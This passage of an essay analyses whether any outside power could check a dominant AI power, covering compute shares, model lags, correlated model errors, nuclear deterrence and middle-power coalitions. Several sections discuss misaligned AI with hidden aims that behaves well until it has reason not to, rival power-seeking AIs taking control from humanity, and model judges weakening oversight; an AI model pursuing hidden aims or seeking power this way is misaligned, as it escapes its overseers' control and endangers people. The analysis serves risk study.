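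Even a country with 99 per cent of world output could not safely attack one that could destroy its cities. Wealth would end the nuclear balance only if it bought a way to disable other countries' weapons.

### Dependence on a few systems

A world can lose its independent parts without any one country becoming dominant. Two hundred sovereign states could be rivals, with power well balanced among them, and still all use copies of the same AI to run their power grids, write their software and advise their ministers. A defect in the AI would then affect all of them.

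Ordinary software has already failed on many computers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Computers with other operating systems kept working, and technicians used them to find out how to repair the crashed ones.

A hidden aim in an AI would be worse than a fault that makes it crash, because a crash is obvious and an AI with its own purposes could behave well until it had a reason not to. Such an AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. If everyone uses one model and it has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden aim, there is a 10 per cent chance that the aim is everywhere. If the world divides its work among five models, each with an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at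 least one has a hidden aim rises to 41 per cent, but the chance that all five do is one in 100,000, so there would usually be a sound model left to check the others. These figures hold only if the chances are independent, and models from different companies may share a defect if the companies train them on the same data or with the same methods.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described a future directed by "the values of one to 10 minds" and said that nobody yet knows how to choose those values. Millions of copies might be at work, but they would all have the same values.

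Copies of one AI might also cooperate better than people do. Large organisations have usually become harder to run as they grew, partly because their members have different interests and do not fully trust each other. A commenter on the 2026 essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests that copies of one AI would largely avoid this problem. A caliph had to fear that his distant governors would break away, but an AI's copies might have no wish to. An empire run by AI would then be more durable than earlier ones, even if the AI were misaligned.

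People would still depend on a central AI even if it had good intentions. Some hope for a powerful AI that cares about humanity and distributes resources well, which *All Watched Over* (2026) describes as a benevolent dictator. The essay argues that people have to spread AI's power from the start, because centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future. This is sensible, since someone who depends entirely on a system is in a poor position to demand independence from it later.

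### Moving faster than a coalition

The essay on "escape velocity" defines the term as a threshold beyond which an actor's power sustains itself. On this account, an actor becomes a hegemon if it passes the threshold before the threatened parties can recognise the danger, agree on what to do and use their strength against it. Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all began by moving faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed after their expansion slowed. The essay predicts that a ten-year transition to superintelligence would be much less likely to produce a hegemon than a sudden one.

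The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, turn a simple version of this into a formula. They imagine two AI systems that both seek power, one of which starts later. The leader defeats the other if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far behind the second system starts. If the lag is 60 days, the attack takes 6 days to prepare and the defence 3, the leader wins almost certainly, since it strikes before its rival exists. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, the rival has its defence ready on day 18 and almost certainly survives. How quickly AI develops overall makes no difference in this model, because it delays both sides equally.

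Attackers may have the advantage in computer warfare when neither side has invested much. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a system with many, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. A defender who invests enough to find and repair nearly every flaw may gain the advantage.

A coalition of states has a harder task than the defender in this model because it also has to notice the danger and reach agreement. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed a large, illegal Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American inspectors did not enter its laboratories until January 1991. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* cites the episode to suggest that a few token concessions could delay action by other governments for the months a leading AI project might need.

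The United States entered the Second World War 27 months after war began in Europe, because Japan attacked it and Germany then declared war on it. The coalition might have taken even longer to form if Hitler and the Japanese government had been more patient, so the American case is less reassuring than the 27-month delay alone makes it look.

Fear of losing could also break up a coalition before it was defeated. As ACOUP observes of Rome's wars in Italy, once states can no longer balance a leading power, it is in their interest to support it. A government that expected a rival to become unbeatable within six months would have reason to seek terms immediately, and each government that did so would make that outcome more likely.

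The essay on escape velocity finds signs that companies have begun to resist. It cites a price war that Meta started, an alliance of large AI companies in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the American government's disputes with Anthropic, the leading company in the essay's account. Some of this may be balancing, but companies cut prices for many reasons. The evidence is also hard to tell apart from ordinary friction, as was the evidence for "soft balancing" against the United States after 1991.

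### Whether a single power is the natural result

David Matolcsi, who works at the European Union's AI Office but was writing for himself, argued in 2026 that one power will probably gain lasting military dominance within a lifetime. That power could be a country that won a war, a coalition formed by treaty, or a misaligned AI. For no power to become dominant, he argued, hostile great powers would have to keep building better AI and pointing weapons at each other indefinitely, and either no side would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the rest or every side that did would choose not to. He considered this possible but unlikely.

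Matolcsi does not welcome any of this, and he wants AI development to stop for a long time if it happens. He is thinking of something much stronger than the lead the United States had in 2000. He doubts that the United States could have forced China to give up an AI programme even then, because China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have intervened.

The argument has the same structure as Wight's and the same gap, because empires break up too. Matolcsi fills the gap with AI that watches every country for forbidden weapons and is too strong for any government to switch off. His forecast depends on AI both winning dominance for someone and making it last.

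The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that unipolarity is as natural as it seems to people who write about AI, and suspects that it seems so partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. *Distributed vs centralized agents*, a set of his slides, suggests a reason. Centralised agents are more efficient than distributed ones but less robust, and robustness is very hard to model because it means coping with events that nobody predicted. A theorist who compares the two on paper will therefore tend to see the efficiency and miss the robustness. One commenter replied that a world of several competing AIs would not last, since each would want to stop the others from overtaking it. But European kings had the same motive for centuries and did not succeed.

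*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) gives three reasons to expect several AI powers rather than one. A system twice as capable may get less than twice the results, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are close together in capability. Any of these would make it harder for one system to improve itself until it was too far ahead for others to catch up.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) treats it as a serious possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice. It considers a private company the least likely to do this, because the company's own government can watch it and take it over. Foreign governments could also threaten war or withhold essential parts for making chips until the leading project shared its AI. These threats would work less well against a consortium of governments that included the whole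 chip supply chain, because fewer strong states would be left outside it.

An attempt at dominance might provoke resistance that defeats it but still does terrible damage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers how a nuclear power would respond to a report that a rival was three months from being able to disable its weapons. Likely responses include threats, sabotage and a pre-emptive attack. The author guesses that there is about a 17 per cent chance that one nation ends up in control, a 25 per cent chance of a lasting balance, and a 58 per cent chance that humanity loses control or dies out. The author thinks the leading project is twice as likely to try for dominance as for a balance, and expects most attempts at dominance to end in catastrophe because they leave so little time for safety.

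Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also disputes that centralised development is inevitable, and guesses that it would be harmful overall because it would concentrate power.

A broader doubt is that people and organisations change slowly. Even if AI keeps improving quickly and automates AI research, its effects could be delayed until firms, professions and governments reorganise their work around it. AI also does best at tasks with checkable answers, such as proving a theorem, and running a country or a war is mostly not that kind of task.

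If AI spreads only as fast as organisations can adopt it, it seems implausible that the leading country would outgrow the rest of the world within a few years, because its own hospitals, builders and ministries would also adopt AI slowly. But slow institutions may not protect anyone against a sudden move. Parliaments and alliances would be slow too, and a company whose AI did most of its work would have fewer people to retrain than the governments trying to restrain it. Even with slow adoption, people would still come to rely on the same few systems, though over decades.

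### Humanity among rival AI systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that losing control to several rival, misaligned AI systems would probably be safer for people than losing control to one. In their example, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. A single winner would have only that chance of being on humanity's side, but about a tenth of a large population of systems would be, and these could act as humanity's advocates. Even without advocates, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

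This argument is reassuring only if there are many AI systems. If each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one of three does is 27 per cent. If all three inherited their values from the same training methods, the chance could be close to 10 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs.

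Small powers have sometimes done well between large ones. The duchy of Savoy, which controlled passes through the western Alps, changed sides repeatedly during the wars of Louis XIV. In 1713 its duke gained the crown of Sicily. Poland had far more people and did much worse. In 1772 Austria was alarmed by Russia's victories over the Ottomans, and the two might have gone to war. Instead they and Prussia each took a piece of Poland, and by 1795 they had taken all of it. The three powers remained rivals, but they kept their rivalry from becoming a war by dividing Poland.

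Humanity looks more like Poland than Britain when judged by the conditions for a rescue in Dehio's account. The rival AIs could reach it, since people live where the data centres and power lines are and would depend on the same networks. It might be too slow to act in time. Whether it was strong enough to matter would depend on how much the AIs still needed human labour and human-run factories. The only condition it would surely meet is having a motive, which was the least dependable condition for Europe's rescuers.

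Human help would be valuable to competing AIs only if they expected to fight. Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it won. Each can expect 30 from a war and 50 from an even split. If human support raised one side's chance of victory from 50 to 70 per cent, that side could expect 50 from a war (70 − 20), which is no better than an even split even before it gives the humans anything. If each side would lose only 5 by fighting, the same support would raise that side's expected gain from a war to 65, and it could offer the humans up to 15 without doing worse than an even split. The other AI might then propose a more generous split, and the first would withdraw its offer to the humans.

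Rival AIs might be good at reaching settlements with each other. In the discussion of *Distributed vs centralized agents*, Wei Dai suggested that agents with different values might agree to replace their values with a shared compromise, after which they would have no reason to deceive each other. Another commenter expected the leading AIs to cooperate in stopping any others from advancing. People would have no obvious place in either agreement.

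These bargains may be difficult. Dai, who helped develop a theory of how advanced agents could cooperate despite different values, admitted that after many years it had produced no good account of how they would. Ngo pointed out that even two agents with identical values may not be certain of the match, so each would still prefer to hold the resources itself. Mistrust among the AIs would give humans more room to bargain, but it would also make a war that could kill humans more likely.

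Humanity's bargaining position would probably weaken over time. Early on, the AIs would need people to run mines, chip factories and power stations, so people would have some leverage if they threatened to stop work or side with a rival. That leverage would shrink as robots became able to do the same work. The dukes of Savoy, by contrast, could use their control of the Alpine passes to bargain more than once because the passes stayed where they were.

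## How much independent AI capacity exists in 2026

The less AI capacity there is outside the leaders' control, the closer the world is to an AI order with no outside power that could restore a balance. Researchers can now estimate fairly well who has the chips, and roughly how far released models lag behind one another. They know less about whether models from different companies would fail in different ways, which matters just as much if the danger is a fault they all share.

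### Who has the computing power

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI. In October 2026 it used customs records to estimate where AI chips had gone, which is possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made there. That leaves 18 per cent for all other countries, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes in its summary of a TIME essay. The American share seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026.

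Other estimates differ somewhat. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the combined performance of large chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share will recover a little by 2031 and that Europe's will be only about 5 per cent.

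| Share of AI computing power, per cent | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location, added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | Mid-2026 | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| By cluster performance (Segal) | May 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Forecast (Europe 2031) | 2031 | 69 | 15 | 16 |

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculates. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

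Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips, puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent. Smuggling could explain most of the difference between this figure and the 10 per cent from customs records. Researchers count computing power in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the middle estimate would add about 4 percentage points to the Chinese share.

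The companies that train the best models often own little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Together they were using a little over a third of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Anthropic rents from Google, a direct competitor, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both, so the five developers are less independent of one another than they appear.

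American computing power is also divided among developers, which the national totals don't show. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips were about a third of China's computing power, which implies a Chinese total of around 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI was using. The Chinese government could have matched the largest American developer at that time by putting every chip in the country into one project. Parrack treats this as a serious objection to relying on the American lead. But such a project would have left every other Chinese user without chips, and OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025.

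### How many months behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the start of 2026, it reported that American companies had made every model to top the index since 2023. The best Chinese model had trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of between four and fourteen months. Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. An American government evaluation from May 2026 found a similar gap. In an online discussion of that evaluation, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one participant objected that nobody else could run some of the government's tests, so a Chinese evaluator might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

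Stanford's AI Index differs from all of these. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the index reported that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Both findings can be right, because when models improve this quickly, a lead of several months can look small as a percentage. On Epoch's index, a lag of about four months equals 8 points, which is less than 5 per cent of November's record score of 174.

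scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that a follower's lag in months also depends on how it is measured. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and another that scores 110 in July, and a follower releases one that scores 105 in October. The follower is nine months behind if compared with the January model, which it beats, but three months behind if compared with the July model, which it doesn't match. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag six months. scaling01 prefers to use smooth lines like this one.

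Open-weight models are a similar distance behind. Epoch AI calculated in May that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for computer security in October and about seven months for a visual reasoning test in September.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) warns that closed models still tend to be more reliable than open ones with the same scores. Companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, which is another reason the true gap is probably wider than the tests indicate. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch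 sees this as a reason to think the lag exceeds four months.

The two lags largely describe the same models, because Chinese companies make GLM, Kimi and most other leading open-weight models. This weakens the case for counting China and the open-weight models as separate reserves. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run short of money before their rivals, perhaps before the end of 2026. Epoch found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If those firms stopped publishing their models, both reserves would shrink at once.

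### The chips everyone needs

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, far more than any country could easily supply alone. The tightest bottleneck is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC itself depends on machines from the United States and its allies, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. Two South Korean companies make most of this memory.

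China's main attempt to escape this dependence is Huawei's line of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and even that requires foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

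Chinese companies can probably do more with these chips than one would expect from the totals. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, China can train a very large model without Nvidia, although the number of parameters is not a measure of how good the model is.

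A country that already has chips can keep using them after its supplies stop, but its share of the world's computing power falls quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at the same rate, a country that had 10 per cent of it and received no more chips would have 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two.

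The United States is exposed too. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China supplies more than 5 per cent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, and has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chip production needs. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips to almost everyone. Epoch nevertheless estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States. Both countries have a reason for caution because each can hurt the other.

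### What narrows the gaps and what widens them

Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a follower has one-ninth of the leader's computing power. It could then run as much AI of today's standard as the leader runs now after

t = ln(9) / ln(13)

years, or about ten months. The leader's costs fall just as fast, so by then it will be running something better. Cheaper AI therefore keeps the delay short without closing the gap. This is good enough for a country that wants AI to translate documents or diagnose illness, because a rival's better model does not make its own translations worse. It is less comforting in a war, where the result depends on who is ahead.

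Even a model several months old can do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave GLM 5.3 the published security fixes for six versions of the Firefox browser that users had not yet received, and that the model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A weaker party could use such a model against a stronger one, but criminals could use it just as easily.

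Computing power helps the leaders more as AI takes over AI research. Parrack argues that in the past, extra chips sped up research only as far as there were people to use them. Now extra chips can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. Segal thinks that if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, the middle powers may never catch up. A company could use an unreleased model for AI research while its rivals were still studying its previous one, and outsiders would see the lead only after it had grown.

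Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. The followers' released models have stayed only months behind the leaders', even though the leaders have at least five times as much computing power. This suggests that computing power has not yet brought a proportionate lead, although some of the followers' progress comes from learning from the leaders' models.

### Whether different models fail differently

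One developer's model is a useful check on another's only if the two do not have the same defect. Most leading companies no longer publish details of their training data, so outsiders cannot measure how much of it overlaps. The overlap is probably large, because all of these companies have drawn heavily on text from the public web.

Trailing AI developers also train models on the output of other models, a method called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models made by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on answers from its own R1. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is correct, some of the models that might serve as a check on Claude were trained partly on its output.

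The best evidence on how independent AI models are from one another concerns ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer can mislead any model and the answer key is sometimes wrong. The agreement is still higher than one would want between a model and the model checking it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges give higher marks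 to models that resemble them.

The evidence is slightly more encouraging for hidden aims than for wrong answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though nothing in the lists referred to them. This generally happened only if both models had started from the same base model. A trait passed on this way would therefore spread easily among the many products built on one open-weight model, but less easily from Claude to a Chinese model with a different base. Distillation can still pass on traits that appear openly in the answers.

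Even a small common source of error would remove most of the safety gained by having several models. With five independent models, the chance that all had a hidden aim was one in 100,000. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that something in their shared training data gives all five the same hidden aim, the overall chance is about two thousand times as high.

### Four candidates for an external reserve

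An external reserve against a leading AI power would have to meet the same conditions as the powers that rescued Europe. Four candidates meet some of those conditions.

| Candidate | Beyond reach | Large enough | In time | Own reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, against the United States | Partly | Partly | Yes, unless the gap suddenly widens | Yes |
| A group of middle powers | No | Partly, through chip supplies | Partly | Partly |
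| Holders of open-weight models | Partly | No | Partly | No common one |
| Institutions that run without AI | Yes, against software faults | Only for basic services | Yes, if staff stay in practice | Partly |

China is the strongest candidate. Its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and its government can direct its companies much more firmly than Washington can direct American ones. But Washington can restrict its supply of chips. Chinese customers also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI notes American rules generally permit, but a change in those rules could quickly end that access. China has between a ninth and a fifth of American computing power, which is enough to run capable models across its economy and armed forces but probably not enough to win a long race. If China lagged by four to nine months, it could still respond to a danger that developed over years, but it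 would be far too late to respond to one that developed in weeks.

China has its own reason to resist American dominance, but that does not make it a protector of other countries' independence, just as Qin's good reasons to resist Jin and Chu did not make it a protector of other states. If China were the leader, the United States would be a much larger reserve against it than China is against the United States now, but other countries would have the same doubt about American motives.

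The middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight that are not leading powers, are weaker than the location of AI infrastructure suggests. Countries outside the United States and China host 18 per cent of recent computing power, almost twice China's share, but American companies own a good part of it. Liu and Turobov distinguish what a country's firms do from what happens on its territory, and warn that neither gives its government control. Vietnam, for example, hosts four recorded positions in the supply chain, while its firms hold only one. Segal adds that the big technology companies could cut a weaker state off from computing power or models during a dispute. The middle powers are therefore exposed to outside pressure, and they have few strong models of their own. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

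The main leverage of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan is in chip production. Together they could stop almost all production of advanced chips, including America's. This would slow a leader's growth within months, but the leader would keep the chips it already had, so the cutoff could come too late. The four also depend on American protection, which Taiwan could hardly risk losing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should build AI infrastructure together and that they have only a short time to pull ahead. If the United States led such a coalition, it would help restore a balance against China but not against the United States.

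No government can recall an open-weight model once enough people have copied it, but governments can still reach the chips that run it. Most of the large data centres belong to the five American companies, and a model on a personal computer cannot compete with millions of copies in a data centre. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware reach the level of the best AI within about a year, so private users can have good AI but seldom the latest. Those who hold open-weight models include hospitals, armies, students and criminals, and they have no common reason to act. The models resemble the refuge that foreign countries once offered more than a reserve of force, because they let people keep working and get a second opinion when a supplier cuts them off or changes its model.

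Institutions that can work without AI are the only candidate for an outside power that a fault in every model would not affect. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. This might have been harder on a more automated grid.

People working without AI can keep basic services going, but they cannot compete with AI in research or war. An institution's staff can also resist a human ruler by refusing orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because officers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Whether staff refuse depends on their loyalties, so an institution without AI only partly meets the condition of having its own reason to act.

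This reserve can disappear without anyone attacking it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI in some colonoscopies. Within a few months, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which the doctors found a growth that might become cancer had fallen from 28 to 22 per cent. The study compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, so AI may not be the whole cause.

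## What could replace an outside power

No state or institution in 2026 could restore a balance in an AI order from outside, as Britain, Russia and the United States did in Europe. There are at least seven proposals for a substitute, but each would replace only part of what the outside world once supplied: force, room to expand, and somewhere to flee to or learn from.

### Nuclear weapons against better AI

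A state that can still destroy an attacker's cities after a surprise attack does not need an outside power to rescue it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment asked in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article whether AI could take that ability away, and discussed the question in detail in an interview with 80,000 Hours. To remove it, an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

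They expect AI to help with all three, but probably not enough. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders also have inexpensive countermeasures, such as playing recordings of submarines underwater, hanging netting over the roads that missile trucks use, and building decoy trucks. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for the captain to open if an attack appears to have destroyed the country. Nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's whole nuclear force.

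Suppose an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers. Its chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and on average three would survive. Most academic strategists think three would be enough to deter an attack. The American government has long held instead that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, and that it should be able to limit the damage. A leader who thought this way might attack without being certain of destroying every launcher.

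In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that deterrence has lasted because overcoming it costs too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side buying interceptors runs out of money first. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, bringing the cost of an interceptor down to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would reverse. The side leading in AI could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar satellites to look for submarine wakes.

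The example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts roughly a tenfold fall, which would only bring it down to the missile's price. Even a tenfold fall is hard to derive from the article's evidence. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of this work for nothing, a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale expects some of it will, because engineers do much of the production work and many parts are expensive only because companies design and test them in small numbers. The rival's costs would also have to stay high, which seems unlikely if its AI is only months behind.

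How fast AI improves matters more than any single weapon. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, concludes that nuclear weapons will protect a state without comparable AI only temporarily. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think such a state could lose its protection if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice if the leading AI state filled the sea with sensors, but they might not notice if it became much better at reading the satellite images it already collected.

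Fear of such a breakthrough could do harm even if nobody achieved it. A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may drive its missile trucks faster, let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or plan to fire at the first warning. All of these make an accident more likely.

Nuclear weapons can replace an outside power's reserve of force, but only for the nine states that have them, and mainly against conquest. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make it give up what it cares about most. But North Korea's missiles would not protect it from a hidden fault in software that its own ministries ran.

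### Coalitions of middle powers

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos.

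If several middle powers owned enough computing power and a good enough model, no foreign government could cut them off like this, and they have started working towards that.

| Project | Commitment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres) | Up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion sought from investors | First sites around mid-2028 |
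| Noetra, Japan | Investment from 44 companies and organisations, and about 27,500 Nvidia chips | General model around fiscal 2028, robotics model around fiscal 2030 |
| South Korea's national model project | Public support for competing groups of companies | Four notable Korean models in the first half of 2026 |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | A deal between a Canadian and a German AI developer | April 2026 |

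Of these, only the deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha joins companies on two continents. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, places it among efforts from Canada to the United Arab Emirates to offer an alternative to American and Chinese AI. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that such countries could build competitive models if they pooled their chips, researchers and data.

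*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years. That would cover about three million advanced chips and salaries high enough to attract researchers from American companies, and would include about $80 billion to keep the support of voters and local interests. If all went well, the coalition might have a model as good as the best within about two years of starting. The European programme comes to about $35 billion including private money, or 7 per cent of Leicht's figure. Leicht does not expect any government to pay for the full version.

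Getting the chips may be harder than raising the money, because they would come from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government could block the sale. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the chip-making machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need. Forethought goes further and suggests that the middle powers threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead. Brookings thinks they should not use their place in the supply chain as leverage at all, because doing so would start the confrontation they want to avoid. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, takes a position in between and finds that controlling a bottleneck is useful in almost any future, but most useful if progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of the cheap ones.

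The threat to turn to China is hard to believe while Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American forces to defend them against China and North Korea. A quieter threat to delay deliveries is more believable. The US government seems aware that an independent bloc could form. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell governments they could not belong to an American-led supply-chain group and also take part in "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with its aims. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

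Leicht dismisses the idea of a cheaper coalition model that stays a few months behind the leaders, arguing that it would be too weak to matter if Washington restricted access to the best AI, and that importing would be cheaper if Washington did not. This argument is persuasive for war and economic competition, but a slightly older model would still be useful as a second source of AI, as open-weight models are. Under their present commitments, the middle powers are building a refuge. They could contribute to a reserve of force mainly by stopping the supply of chips.

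### Keeping some capacity apart

Institutions can also prepare to work without the AI that everyone else uses. A power company can keep manual switches and staff who can use them, and a government can keep copies of its records offline. Estonia has stored copies of essential state databases in Luxembourg since the late 2010s so that it could keep functioning if an invasion or cyberattack disabled its computers at home.

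Practice costs less than one might think. Suppose AI lets a worker do *m* times as much, and the worker spends a fraction *f* of the time without it to stay in practice. The share of output lost is

f × (1 − 1/m)

If staff practise working without AI one day in ten, the loss of output is 5 per cent when AI doubles output and 9 per cent when AI multiplies it by ten. The loss can never exceed the share of time spent practising. That loss seems reasonable for nurses, grid engineers and air traffic controllers.

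The larger cost is keeping enough people. If AI lets ten people do the work of fifty, an office will probably employ only ten. Without AI, those ten can do only a fifth of the work, however well they practise. To keep the full service available, the office would have to keep paying forty people it did not normally need, or keep a list of former staff and retrain them regularly, as armies do with reservists.

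Governments are bad at paying for things they hope never to use. After 2006, California spent more than $200 million on emergency medical equipment, including three 200-bed mobile hospitals and thousands of ventilators. In 2011, short of money, it stopped paying for upkeep, which saved less than $6 million a year, about 3 per cent of what the equipment had cost. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the state had to compete with everyone else for ventilators and hospital beds.

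Such capacity mostly replaces the refuge and the example that other countries once provided, since people who still do a job themselves can tell when a machine is doing it badly. It could also give others time to organise, as Britain did by holding out until its allies were ready.

### Checks inside a single order

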